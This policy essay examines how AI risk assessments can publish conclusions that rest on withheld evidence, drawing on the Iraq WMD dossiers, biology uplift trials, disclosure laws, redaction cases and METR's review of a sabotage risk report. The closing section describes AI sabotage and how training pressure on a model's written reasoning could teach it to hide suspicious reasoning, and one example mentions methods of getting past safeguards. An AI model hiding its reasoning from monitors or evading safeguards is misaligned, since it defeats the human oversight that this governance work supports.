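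The assumption is more plausible for test questions and grading rubrics, which are about equally dangerous whatever the model scored, so readers can infer little from a missing rubric. They can infer more from a missing overall score, because a score describes no method, so a developer can seldom claim that it is too hazardous to publish.

Developers also don't withhold every bad result. If they published half of the bad results and still withheld 60% of the good ones, a withheld result would have a 17% chance of being bad, slightly below the 20% readers started with. Silence would then be mildly reassuring. A developer might publish bad news because a law requires it, or because a dangerous ability also impresses investors. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is about cases like this, where a firm does not know what its audience prefers. The audience for results about AI capabilities includes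 customers and regulators, who may prefer opposite results.

Nobody has measured *b* or *g* for AI developers, so an assessment body can't calculate what a developer's silence means. It can narrow the range by asking each developer whether it ran the test. Answering endangers nobody, and a yes rules out Dye's innocent explanation. If the developer says yes but still won't give the overall result, the body has good reason to lean towards the pessimistic end of the range.

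### How the Iraq assessments lost their caveats

In autumn 2002 the American and British governments each published a paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on secret intelligence. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In July 2004, reports by the US Senate Intelligence Committee and a British committee under Lord Butler compared the public papers with the secret assessments.

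The American assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. Its authors judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reconstituting its nuclear weapons programme, but Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes that they attached numerous qualifiers. The CIA published an unclassified white paper the same month. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* and a press article reposted by Global Policy Forum describe what the Senate committee found when it set the two side by side:

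| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of them |
| A statement that the agencies had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile | Nothing |
| Dissenting opinions on Iraq's weapons capabilities | Key dissents missing |
| Nothing | In one place, threatening language that the CIA had added |

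One of the missing dissents came from US Air Force intelligence, which did not accept that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. The committee concluded that dropping the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

Readers in 2002 could not tell that "we assess" had been removed, because the sentences looked complete without it. A blacked-out line would have shown them that something was missing. The government released the estimate's main judgements only in July 2003, four months after the invasion. When the Senate committee's report came out, its pages on the white paper were still under declassification review at the CIA, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents.

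The CIA's white paper may never have been a real summary of the intelligence estimate. Prados reports in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had insisted on an estimate. That draft could not have included the estimate's caveats, and there was little time to add them later because the agencies finished the estimate in the same month that the CIA published the paper.

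Even a faithful public summary of the classified estimate would have misled people. Kerr reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, and that the agencies had not properly explained the uncertainties to policymakers. Officials who could read the classified version therefore received a flawed assessment, and the public version also left out most of the warnings.

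Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had written its assessments partly for military planning, and its judgements were deliberately precautionary. An officer deciding whether soldiers need protective suits should assume that the enemy may have chemical weapons, even on thin evidence. Butler's committee considered such judgements appropriate for planning, but found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had repeated them in shortened form and without caveats. Citizens who read the dossier naturally took these judgements as descriptions of the weapons Iraq had.

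The intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes was thin, because British intelligence had no agents with first-hand knowledge of them and most reports were inferences. The Arms Control Association says the committee criticised over-reliance on questionable human sources, and The Independent reports that officials later had to withdraw some important claims. PBS (2004) quotes the committee's finding that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, although not beyond them. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had called it "extensive, detailed and authoritative". RFE/RL (2004) reports that the committee judged it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make the intelligence experts' warnings clear. The committee also thought the dossier should not have included a prominent claim that Iraq could deploy weapons within 45 minutes.

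Butler's criticism led to a reform. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, the front page of each Joint Intelligence Committee assessment now has a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, so a minister who reads only that page still sees it.

### Keeping the same uncertainty in the public text

An assessment body can require its public wording to carry the same uncertainty as the restricted text. Editors may then remove a name, a method or a place, but they must keep the words "we assess", any confidence level or dissent, the number of independent sources and the purpose of the original judgement.

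Suppose the restricted text of an AI assessment reads, "We assess with low confidence, from one developer's trial with ten participants, that the model helps with [a particular procedure]." An acceptable public version would replace the procedure with "some laboratory work relevant to pathogens" and keep the rest. "Testing shows that the model helps with laboratory work" is shorter and reveals no more to an attacker, but it changes the finding by omitting the low confidence and the limited evidence behind it.

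The panel can test a draft by giving the restricted text to one group of colleagues and the public text to another, and asking both groups how likely the finding is to be true. If the first group says 30% and the second says 70%, the editors have changed the finding, even if unintentionally.

Sometimes the caveat itself needs to be kept secret. If the white paper had included the line about having little specific information, Iraq would have learned how little the United States knew. Governments can therefore have an honest reason to cut a caveat. The panel should then weaken the claim until it needs no caveat, or omit the claim.

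The British mistake is easy to repeat with AI, because AI companies make precautionary judgements too. A developer that announces it can't rule out a dangerous ability and is adding safeguards is in much the same position as the officer who orders protective suits. The decision may be sensible, but a panel that reported it as "the model has this ability" would be treating a precaution as a finding, as the dossier did.

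### An open trial of novices in a laboratory

The two most important recent pieces of evidence on biological uplift differ greatly in how much an outsider can test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them could use leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus.

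The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the model group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The 95% confidence interval puts the model group's success rate at between about a quarter of the internet group's and 2.6 times it.

An outsider can check much of this. The counts are public, so she can redo the calculation. She can check that the team registered the main measure before the trial began. She can also see that the staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from, and that the team lowered the pass mark for the final core task after the study ended but before anyone learned who had been in which group. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures, but she can look at separate figures for the 128 who stayed. Among those, 80%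 of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference.

A reader can also work out what the trial might have missed. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups, close to a tripling of the odds of success, and had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the team estimates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For a doubling, the trial was nearly as weak as the test that catches 30% of dangerous models. If the reader had thought there was a 20% chance that the models doubled the odds, and assumes a 5% false-positive rate, a non-significant result should lower her estimate to about 14%. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, the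 same result would have lowered it to about 3%.

This calculation is crude because it uses only whether the result was significant. The other data showed signs that the model helped modestly. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later statistical model that pooled the tasks put the typical gain at about 1.4-fold, with anything from a slight loss to a 2.6-fold gain still plausible. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That seems right, and readers can check it themselves.

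Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly and that 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), and bad advice from the models explains part of the failure.

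The reanalysis does not change the headline result, but it changes what that result implies for the future. People's manual skills improve slowly, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that later trials could find more uplift. An assessment body with only the headline figures could not have anticipated this.

The trial was not fully open. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication before allowing it. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group that helped fund the work. Outsiders also can't easily get the models without classifiers that they would need to repeat the trial.

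The bigger problem is the age of the evidence, since no public laboratory trial seems to have tested novices using 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, but says that rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

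Newer computer-based evidence doesn't fill the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but they were answering questions and writing code, and some of the question sets are private. The models were also mostly from mid-2025, so the contrast with the laboratory trial comes more from the kind of task than from any improvement in the models.

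Openly reported results also give people with different views something to agree on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk became notably closer after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. It's hard to know how much the trial contributed, since people also tend to converge when they see what others think.

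### A developer's statement about its own model

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reaches the much more worrying conclusion that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is about replacing the scarce experts such work requires. But it calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

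Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each paired up with an expert in using language models and planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat every team that had one. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial, five teams of three people planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. Most reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

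An outsider can test whether the conclusion follows from these descriptions. All six teams in the crop exercise used Mythos 5, so the exercise can't directly measure what the model added, and the comparison with unaided work depends on the graders' guess about how long that work would take. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five, so the ranking is weak evidence on its own.

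A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. If, for example, five of the seven and one of the three had produced a workable plan, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the comparison group but doesn't give the individual scores, so readers can't tell how clear the actual result was.

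The outsider can't test much else. She can't read the plans, apply the grading rubrics or check how the participants reached their ratings of the model's help. She can't run the model either, because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and blocks advanced biology in the public version. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work. Most of the human trials used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse, and the company did not directly compare that version's performance with the final one's.

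| What an outsider might want to know | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Anthropic on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers fix the measure of success in advance? | Yes, in a public registration | Partly, for automated tests reused from earlier models |
| Do the numbers support the conclusion? | She can recalculate them | She can check the reasoning but not the trial scores |
| How large an effect could the test miss? | Published estimates | Unknown |
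| Could another team repeat it? | Yes, if developers supplied models without classifiers | Not without Anthropic's help |
| Who else has examined the material? | Researchers from SecureBio and RAND | Outside graders and red-teamers, for some of it |

These gaps are no reason to dismiss Anthropic's warning. The company published a bad result that it could have withheld, along with a long list of the model's weaknesses. But the warning also serves the company's interests, because it supports the decision to sell the most capable version only to selected customers and advertises that version's power. Anthropic's earlier evidence was even more limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial that the company reported in 2025, with eight participants and no statistical method.

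Anthropic's warning does not contradict Hong and colleagues, because it is about well-resourced groups using a model from 2026, and they tested novices using models from 2025. A panel that averaged the two into "moderate uplift" would be reporting a finding that neither source supports.

### Working rules for the panel

The panel should say for each conclusion whether it depends on withheld evidence. A general note in the introduction isn't enough, because a minister who reads one page on biological weapons won't connect that page with a note 60 pages earlier. The British front-page box is a good model, and each chapter's summary could include one.

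It should also give the conclusion it would reach without the withheld evidence. From these two sources, it might write:

> Novices who used models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a demanding laboratory sequence than novices who used the internet, though the trial could have missed a doubling of the odds. This finding uses only published evidence. Models from 2026 probably help well-resourced teams considerably more (low confidence), but this finding depends on one developer's tests, whose full results we have not seen. From published data alone, we would conclude only that such help is plausible.

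A government that trusts Anthropic can act on the stronger conclusion, and one that does not can still use the weaker one. But comparing the two conclusions reveals which way the withheld evidence points. That does no harm here because Anthropic has already published its conclusion. The holder of a classified file, however, may not let the panel reveal even that much. The panel should then publish only the conclusion it can support from public evidence, without adjusting it towards what the file suggests.

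The panel should state lower confidence when no second party has seen the evidence. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the strength of the evidence and on how well different lines of evidence agree, and a single unexamined result has no other line of evidence to agree with. Lowering the rating by one step would be a simple default, and an attestation from a qualified outsider could justify restoring it. Anthropic's claims are an intermediate case, since outside graders saw parts of the evidence but worked on tests that Anthropic had arranged.

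When the panel can quantify a test, it can improve on a default by calculating the conclusion for both the weakest and strongest designs it considers plausible, and publishing both results. In the example of the 1,000 models, it would report a risk of 3% to 16% instead of 3%.

Doubt about a developer's evidence can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. If a developer announces that a test found nothing, doubt about the method raises the estimate, from 3% to 10% in that example. Doubt about an announced danger lowers the estimate, but a government may still want to act on a 10% chance of something catastrophic. The panel should therefore state how likely it thinks the danger is and, separately, how confident it is in that estimate, so that readers don't mistake "low confidence" for "low risk".

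## Publishing a partial record and saying what is missing

Once the panel has agreed on a conclusion, it has to publish an incomplete record of the supporting evidence. It can make a detail vaguer, black it out, publish it later, show it only to vetted readers, or publish nothing about it. The choice depends partly on how dangerous the detail is and partly on whether readers can tell that something is missing. Readers who know about a gap can allow for it, which readers of the 2002 white paper on Iraq could not do.

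### Five ways to leave something out

Readers lose the least from *generalising*, because the sentence still makes sense and usually still supports the conclusion. But they can't tell when it has been done, since "laboratory work relevant to viruses" might be the study's own phrase or the panel's replacement for something more specific. The panel could mark such phrases with a symbol, much as the International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk on company documents. Where a symbol would point attackers to one technique, the panel could generalise every row of a table and mark the table as a whole.

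*Redaction* shows readers where text was removed and how much. The length can be useful to them, but it can also reveal what was removed. If only four pathogens could plausibly fill a gap, the width of the black bar may show which one does. A fixed-length marker avoids this. Editors also have to delete the text, not just cover it. In 2009 the US Transportation Security Administration posted an airport screening manual whose blacked-out passages anyone could recover by copying and pasting them.

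*Delay* needs a set date or event that ends it, and someone responsible for acting when it comes. Otherwise the material may stay secret simply because nobody gets round to releasing it.

*Restricting* a detail to vetted readers takes more preparation. Someone has to store the material, decide who qualifies, answer applications and pay for all this over many years. Other readers still can't see the detail, but they know that some people outside the panel can.

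The panel can also *publish nothing* about a piece of evidence. This is reasonable only if the evidence's existence is itself secret, as it may be with an intelligence report. Otherwise, the panel can at least disclose that the evidence exists. It makes sense to consider the five options in this order and stop at the first that removes the danger.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM has the most detailed rules for reporting a test of dangerous capabilities when some details are withheld. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, apply to benchmark tests on chemistry and biology in developers' model reports.

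| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report | What STREAM flags as possibly too sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested, the type of attacker, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Parts of the sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | Parts of the grading instructions |
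| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers drew out its abilities | Ways of getting past safeguards, and some elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Nothing |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison | Nothing |
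| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | Sensitive parts of the disagreements |

No item in the two groups on scores and human comparisons is flagged, so STREAM's list does not support a developer that withholds its overall score or the number of experts it compared the model with. McCaslin and colleagues do allow omissions elsewhere if the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

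Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the model report. The statement only has to be "relevant to this information", which leaves its content largely open.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement, worth a whole point. For agreement between human graders, the minimum is to state whether agreement was high, and the fuller requirement is a statistic. A developer with an invented test of 80 questions could meet it in full like this:

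> Three virologists graded each answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. They disagreed most often about answers that were correct but left out a step.

None of this helps an attacker, so there is no reason to omit any of it. The criterion on safeguards is harder. It asks which safeguards were on, whether the testers tried to get past them, how much effort they made and how often the model refused. The same developer could meet it with an omission:

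> We tested the model with all its public safeguards on. Our staff spent 200 hours developing 31 ways of getting past them, and the model still refused 6 of the 80 questions. We have left out the wording of these methods because some still work. We gave all 31 to the national AI security institute, which states: "We read the 31 methods and repeated the test with ten of them. Our scores were within two points of the developer's. We did not see the developer's transcripts."

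This version gives readers everything the criterion requires except the attackers' part. A developer would most like to cut the institute's last sentence, because it shows which part of the claim nobody outside the company has checked.

McCaslin and colleagues count only what is in the model report itself, so if the human scores are in a separate academic paper, the developer has to repeat them in the report. They consider a report too thin for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all 28 criteria. STREAM's criteria cover the reporting and not the quality of the test, so a report on a useless test could still satisfy all of them.

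One of their examples also shows how much an omission can hide. The invented developer lists "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence for its conclusion. It gives no details because of the hazard, but says the tests confirmed that a higher risk level was unnecessary. Six government specialists agreed with the overall rating. Mentioning the tests is better than leaving them out, but a reader can't tell whether the model did badly in all 12 scenarios or fairly well in three of them. The developer could safely have added the number of scenarios that caused concern.

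In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on reporting uplift trials, such as describing how the testers chose the task, recruited participants and stopped the comparison group from using AI. Adoption is also a problem, as Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have seldom taken up documentation that requires them to fill in new forms by hand. They also found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Most of those benchmarks test ordinary abilities, but the figure suggests that when a developer leaves something out, readers will rarely find it in someone else's report.

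### What the law lets developers remove

STREAM is voluntary, but California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes some reporting compulsory for developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases such a model.

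The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike STREAM, the redaction rule doesn't require the developer to show the unredacted text to anyone.

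The duty to explain redactions also appears easy to avoid, because the law requires only summaries. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of its summary has made no redaction to explain. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state's attorney general, who enforces it, would first have to discover that the result existed.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains a nearly identical rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The first version went further than California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it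 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials, and it required a yearly independent audit with a published summary. Neither requirement appears in the transparency and reporting sections of the amended text.

The New York State Legislature set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but ruled out private lawsuits. A scientist who thinks a redaction hides a bad result can complain to the attorney general but can't sue. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

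California and New York exempt certain reports from their public records laws, including companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2028, New York's new AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 10.2 of its safety and security chapter, signatories publish summarised versions of their safety framework and model reports "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a model report's summary must include high-level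 descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish this summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
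| Must the developer explain what it removed? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No express duty |
| Who receives the full text? | Nobody automatically | The EU's AI Office, apart from redactions that national security law requires |
| How long must the developer keep its records? | Five years for redacted text | At least ten years for supporting documentation |

The American rules give the public a better explanation of each gap, while the European rule gives a regulator the full report. An assessment body could ask for both. It should also ask holders to keep the full text for longer than five years. Otherwise, if a dispute arises in 2033 over a finding from 2027, the redacted passages may no longer exist.

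### Why redaction failed for the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted a similar one to *Nature*.

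The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions but removing the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to get the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

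The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of 22 people in Geneva in February 2012, most of them flu researchers or health officials. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and it granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

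The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits better and made it clearer that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Officials had told the board more about how the results could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. The lack of a way to share the removed details also mattered, because the case for redaction had depended on having one.

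Sharing the details only with people who had a good reason to see them was difficult, partly because this group included health officials in every country with infected poultry, vaccine makers and many academic laboratories. If 500 people had received the details, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been over 99%. Sharing the details with only a few laboratories would have been safer, but most of the officials looking for the mutations would not have known what to look for.

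It was also unclear who should hold the details. The WHO had no system for vetting scientists. A US list of approved scientists would have been politically difficult because one of the viruses came from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing flu samples a few years earlier in protest at how little it got in return. Countries had agreed on new terms for sharing flu viruses and their benefits only in 2011, and letting the US government decide who could read about an Indonesian virus would have strained that agreement.

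American law also made it awkward to publish part of the research and share the rest selectively. Export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, but sharing the withheld details with selected foreigners could have required licences. If the government had kept the unclassified details, someone could have requested them under freedom of information law. The participants in Geneva concluded that nobody could solve these problems quickly, and the flu experts among them didn't want to wait.

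Redaction might not have offered much protection. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers had read both papers. Kawaoka argued that enough was already public for a capable group to repeat the work. He had an obvious interest in publication. His claim was at least plausible for expert attackers, but weaker for less skilled ones, who benefit most from a written method.

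It is hard to tell from this case whether publication was the right decision. No known attack has used the papers, but one was unlikely anyway. The case does show that it is too late to design an access system after the board has recommended redaction and the journals are waiting.

### The Salisbury report and the power-grid study

On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents, and asked the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to test its findings independently. On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary in which it confirmed the British identification of the chemical without naming it, and added that the sample was very pure. The chemical's name and structure were in a classified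 report available to all member states.

Britain had asked the OPCW to share the full report this widely, and Russia was among the members that received it. Two days after the summary came out, the Russian foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, an incapacitating agent called BZ. The OPCW's director-general told a meeting of member states on 18 April that a substance used to make BZ had been in a control sample, which the OPCW had prepared to check that the laboratories were working properly.

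The public could not verify his explanation, but more than 190 governments could compare it with the full report. If the report had gone only to Britain's allies, Russia could have accused them of hiding the result. The full version is still classified, but some of the information became public in November 2019, when the member states added Novichok agents to the treaty's public list of controlled chemicals.

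In the other case, the agency that commissioned the study also controlled its release. The Department of Homeland Security paid the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study how terrorists might attack the electricity grid. The council finished its report in 2007 and concluded that a well-planned attack could leave large parts of the country without normal power for weeks or months. Large transformers were a particular weakness because manufacturers build them to order and replacing one can take many months. The council recommended developing and stockpiling spares.

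The department classified the whole report. The council thought the report contained no restricted information and asked for the guidance behind the decision, but the department didn't provide it. In August 2010 the council formally requested a new review. Two years later the department approved the report for release, except for several pages that remained restricted to readers with a clearance. The council published the report in November 2012.

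The department seems to have acted on some of the advice in the meantime, since it tested a transportable spare transformer in 2012. But for five years, electricity companies without access, state regulators and most of the public could not use the report or criticise it. The department eventually decided that only a few pages needed protection. Some passages may have been more sensitive in 2007 than in 2012, but the whole report is very unlikely to have been. If the department had reviewed it page by page at the start, it would probably have released most of it much sooner.

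### Tiered access for AI-designed proteins

In one study, Microsoft researchers and several partners avoided the main problem with the H5N1 papers by arranging access before publication. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous toxin or virus. The researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, changing their sequences while trying to preserve their function. The screening software missed many of the tens of thousands of resulting variants.

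The researchers worked privately with the makers of the software from 2023 and developed a patch. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025. After the patch, the software caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers had judged this by computer and had not produced the proteins, so nobody could be sure how many variants were dangerous.

The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts this material into levels by hazard. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and accept conditions on its use. Microsoft funded IBBIS to run the system long term. The arrangement also allows for lowering the restrictions if the material becomes less dangerous, and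 for a successor if IBBIS closes.

IBBIS is independent of Microsoft but not entirely independent of the study, because a member of its staff co-wrote the paper. It also relies on Microsoft's funding for this work. Neither fact suggests that IBBIS would turn away a critic, but an assessment body that copies the arrangement should choose a holder that took no part in the research. The body could also publish each year how many people applied, how many the holder refused and why. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the holder was vetting applicants carefully or just approving its friends.

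The task was easier than with H5N1 because relatively few people need the protein variants, mainly makers of screening software and researchers who test it, and the authors were not under pressure from an outbreak. Most readers only need to know that their supplier has installed the patch.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Who decided | Who could appeal | Who got the full version | Was it released later? |
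|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | The journals and authors, on the advice of a US board; the Dutch government could refuse an export licence | No formal appeal, but the authors sent revised papers and the board voted again | Reviewers and officials, but no wider group of scientists | Yes, within about six months of the first advice |
| Salisbury report | The OPCW, at Britain's request | Member states could object at its meetings; the public could not | All member states, including Russia | No, though the treaty's list later named Novichok agents |
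| Power-grid study | The Department of Homeland Security | The National Research Council, to the same department | Readers with a US clearance | Yes, after five years, except for several pages |
| AI-designed proteins | The authors and *Science*, with IBBIS | No clear public procedure | Applicants whom IBBIS approves | Not yet, but the rules allow it |

An ordinary reader could not get a decision reconsidered in any of these cases. The successful challenges came from people who had already seen the material, and the National Research Council still needed years. An AI panel could do better with little effort by letting anyone request a review and having someone other than the original decision-maker decide the outcome.

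The panel should also give the full version to at least one party that is likely to disagree with it. Doing so made the Salisbury summary credible, even though it didn't name the poison. For a finding about a company's model, that party might be a scientist from a rival country or a researcher who has publicly doubted the danger. The OPCW's approach suits results better than methods, though. It was reasonable to tell more than 190 governments which chemical the attackers had used, but it would be reckless to send them all a protocol for altering a pathogen.

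The power-grid case is the best argument for a fixed review date. Without one, secrecy continues until someone objects, and the people best placed to object often depend on the agency that imposed it. The panel could review each omission with every annual report and publish the result even if nothing has changed.

### A model disclosure statement

The panel can put most of this into a short statement beside each finding that depends on withheld evidence. The statement should list what is missing by type and give a separate reason for each type, so that a commercial secret doesn't pass as a dangerous one. If even the type is secret, the panel should write that it has removed something it cannot describe. For the fictional trial of 120 novices, the statement might read:

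> This finding uses an unpublished study by [institute]. We describe its laboratory tasks only in general terms, and have removed the grading rubric, the steps at which participants failed and the transcripts, because these details could help someone make a weapon. We have removed nothing for commercial reasons. We will publish the prompts that got past the chatbot's safeguards once the chatbot's developer has blocked them. [Name], who works for neither the institute nor the developer, has read the full study, and her statement is on page [number]. [Holder] will keep the full text until [year] and accepts applications to read it. From public evidence alone, we would conclude only that [weaker finding]. We will review these omissions by [date], and anyone may ask [independent reviewer] to do so sooner.

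## Letting outsiders check conclusions without seeing the evidence

Readers of a disclosure statement learn what the panel has left out, but they still have to trust that the missing material exists and supports the finding. Several methods let them check some of this for themselves. They may want to know whether the evidence is real, whether anyone has altered it, whether the method was sound and whether the conclusion follows. Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 30% on a secret test of 80 questions about pathogens, and concludes that the model would be little help to a novice. A cryptographic code can show that nobody changed the questions afterwards, but it can't show that they are about pathogens.

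### Attestation: METR's reviews of Anthropic

An attester reads the withheld evidence, questions its holder and publishes her judgement after the holder has checked the text for secrets. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are much fuller than the short statements that STREAM accepts.

The first review was about sabotage, harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for Anthropic's models of summer 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff saw the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour. They also asked Anthropic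 to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a relevant ability. They wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when they published.

METR's questions led Anthropic to find an error that the documents had not revealed. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction still depended on the company's honesty, because Anthropic found the error itself and then told METR.

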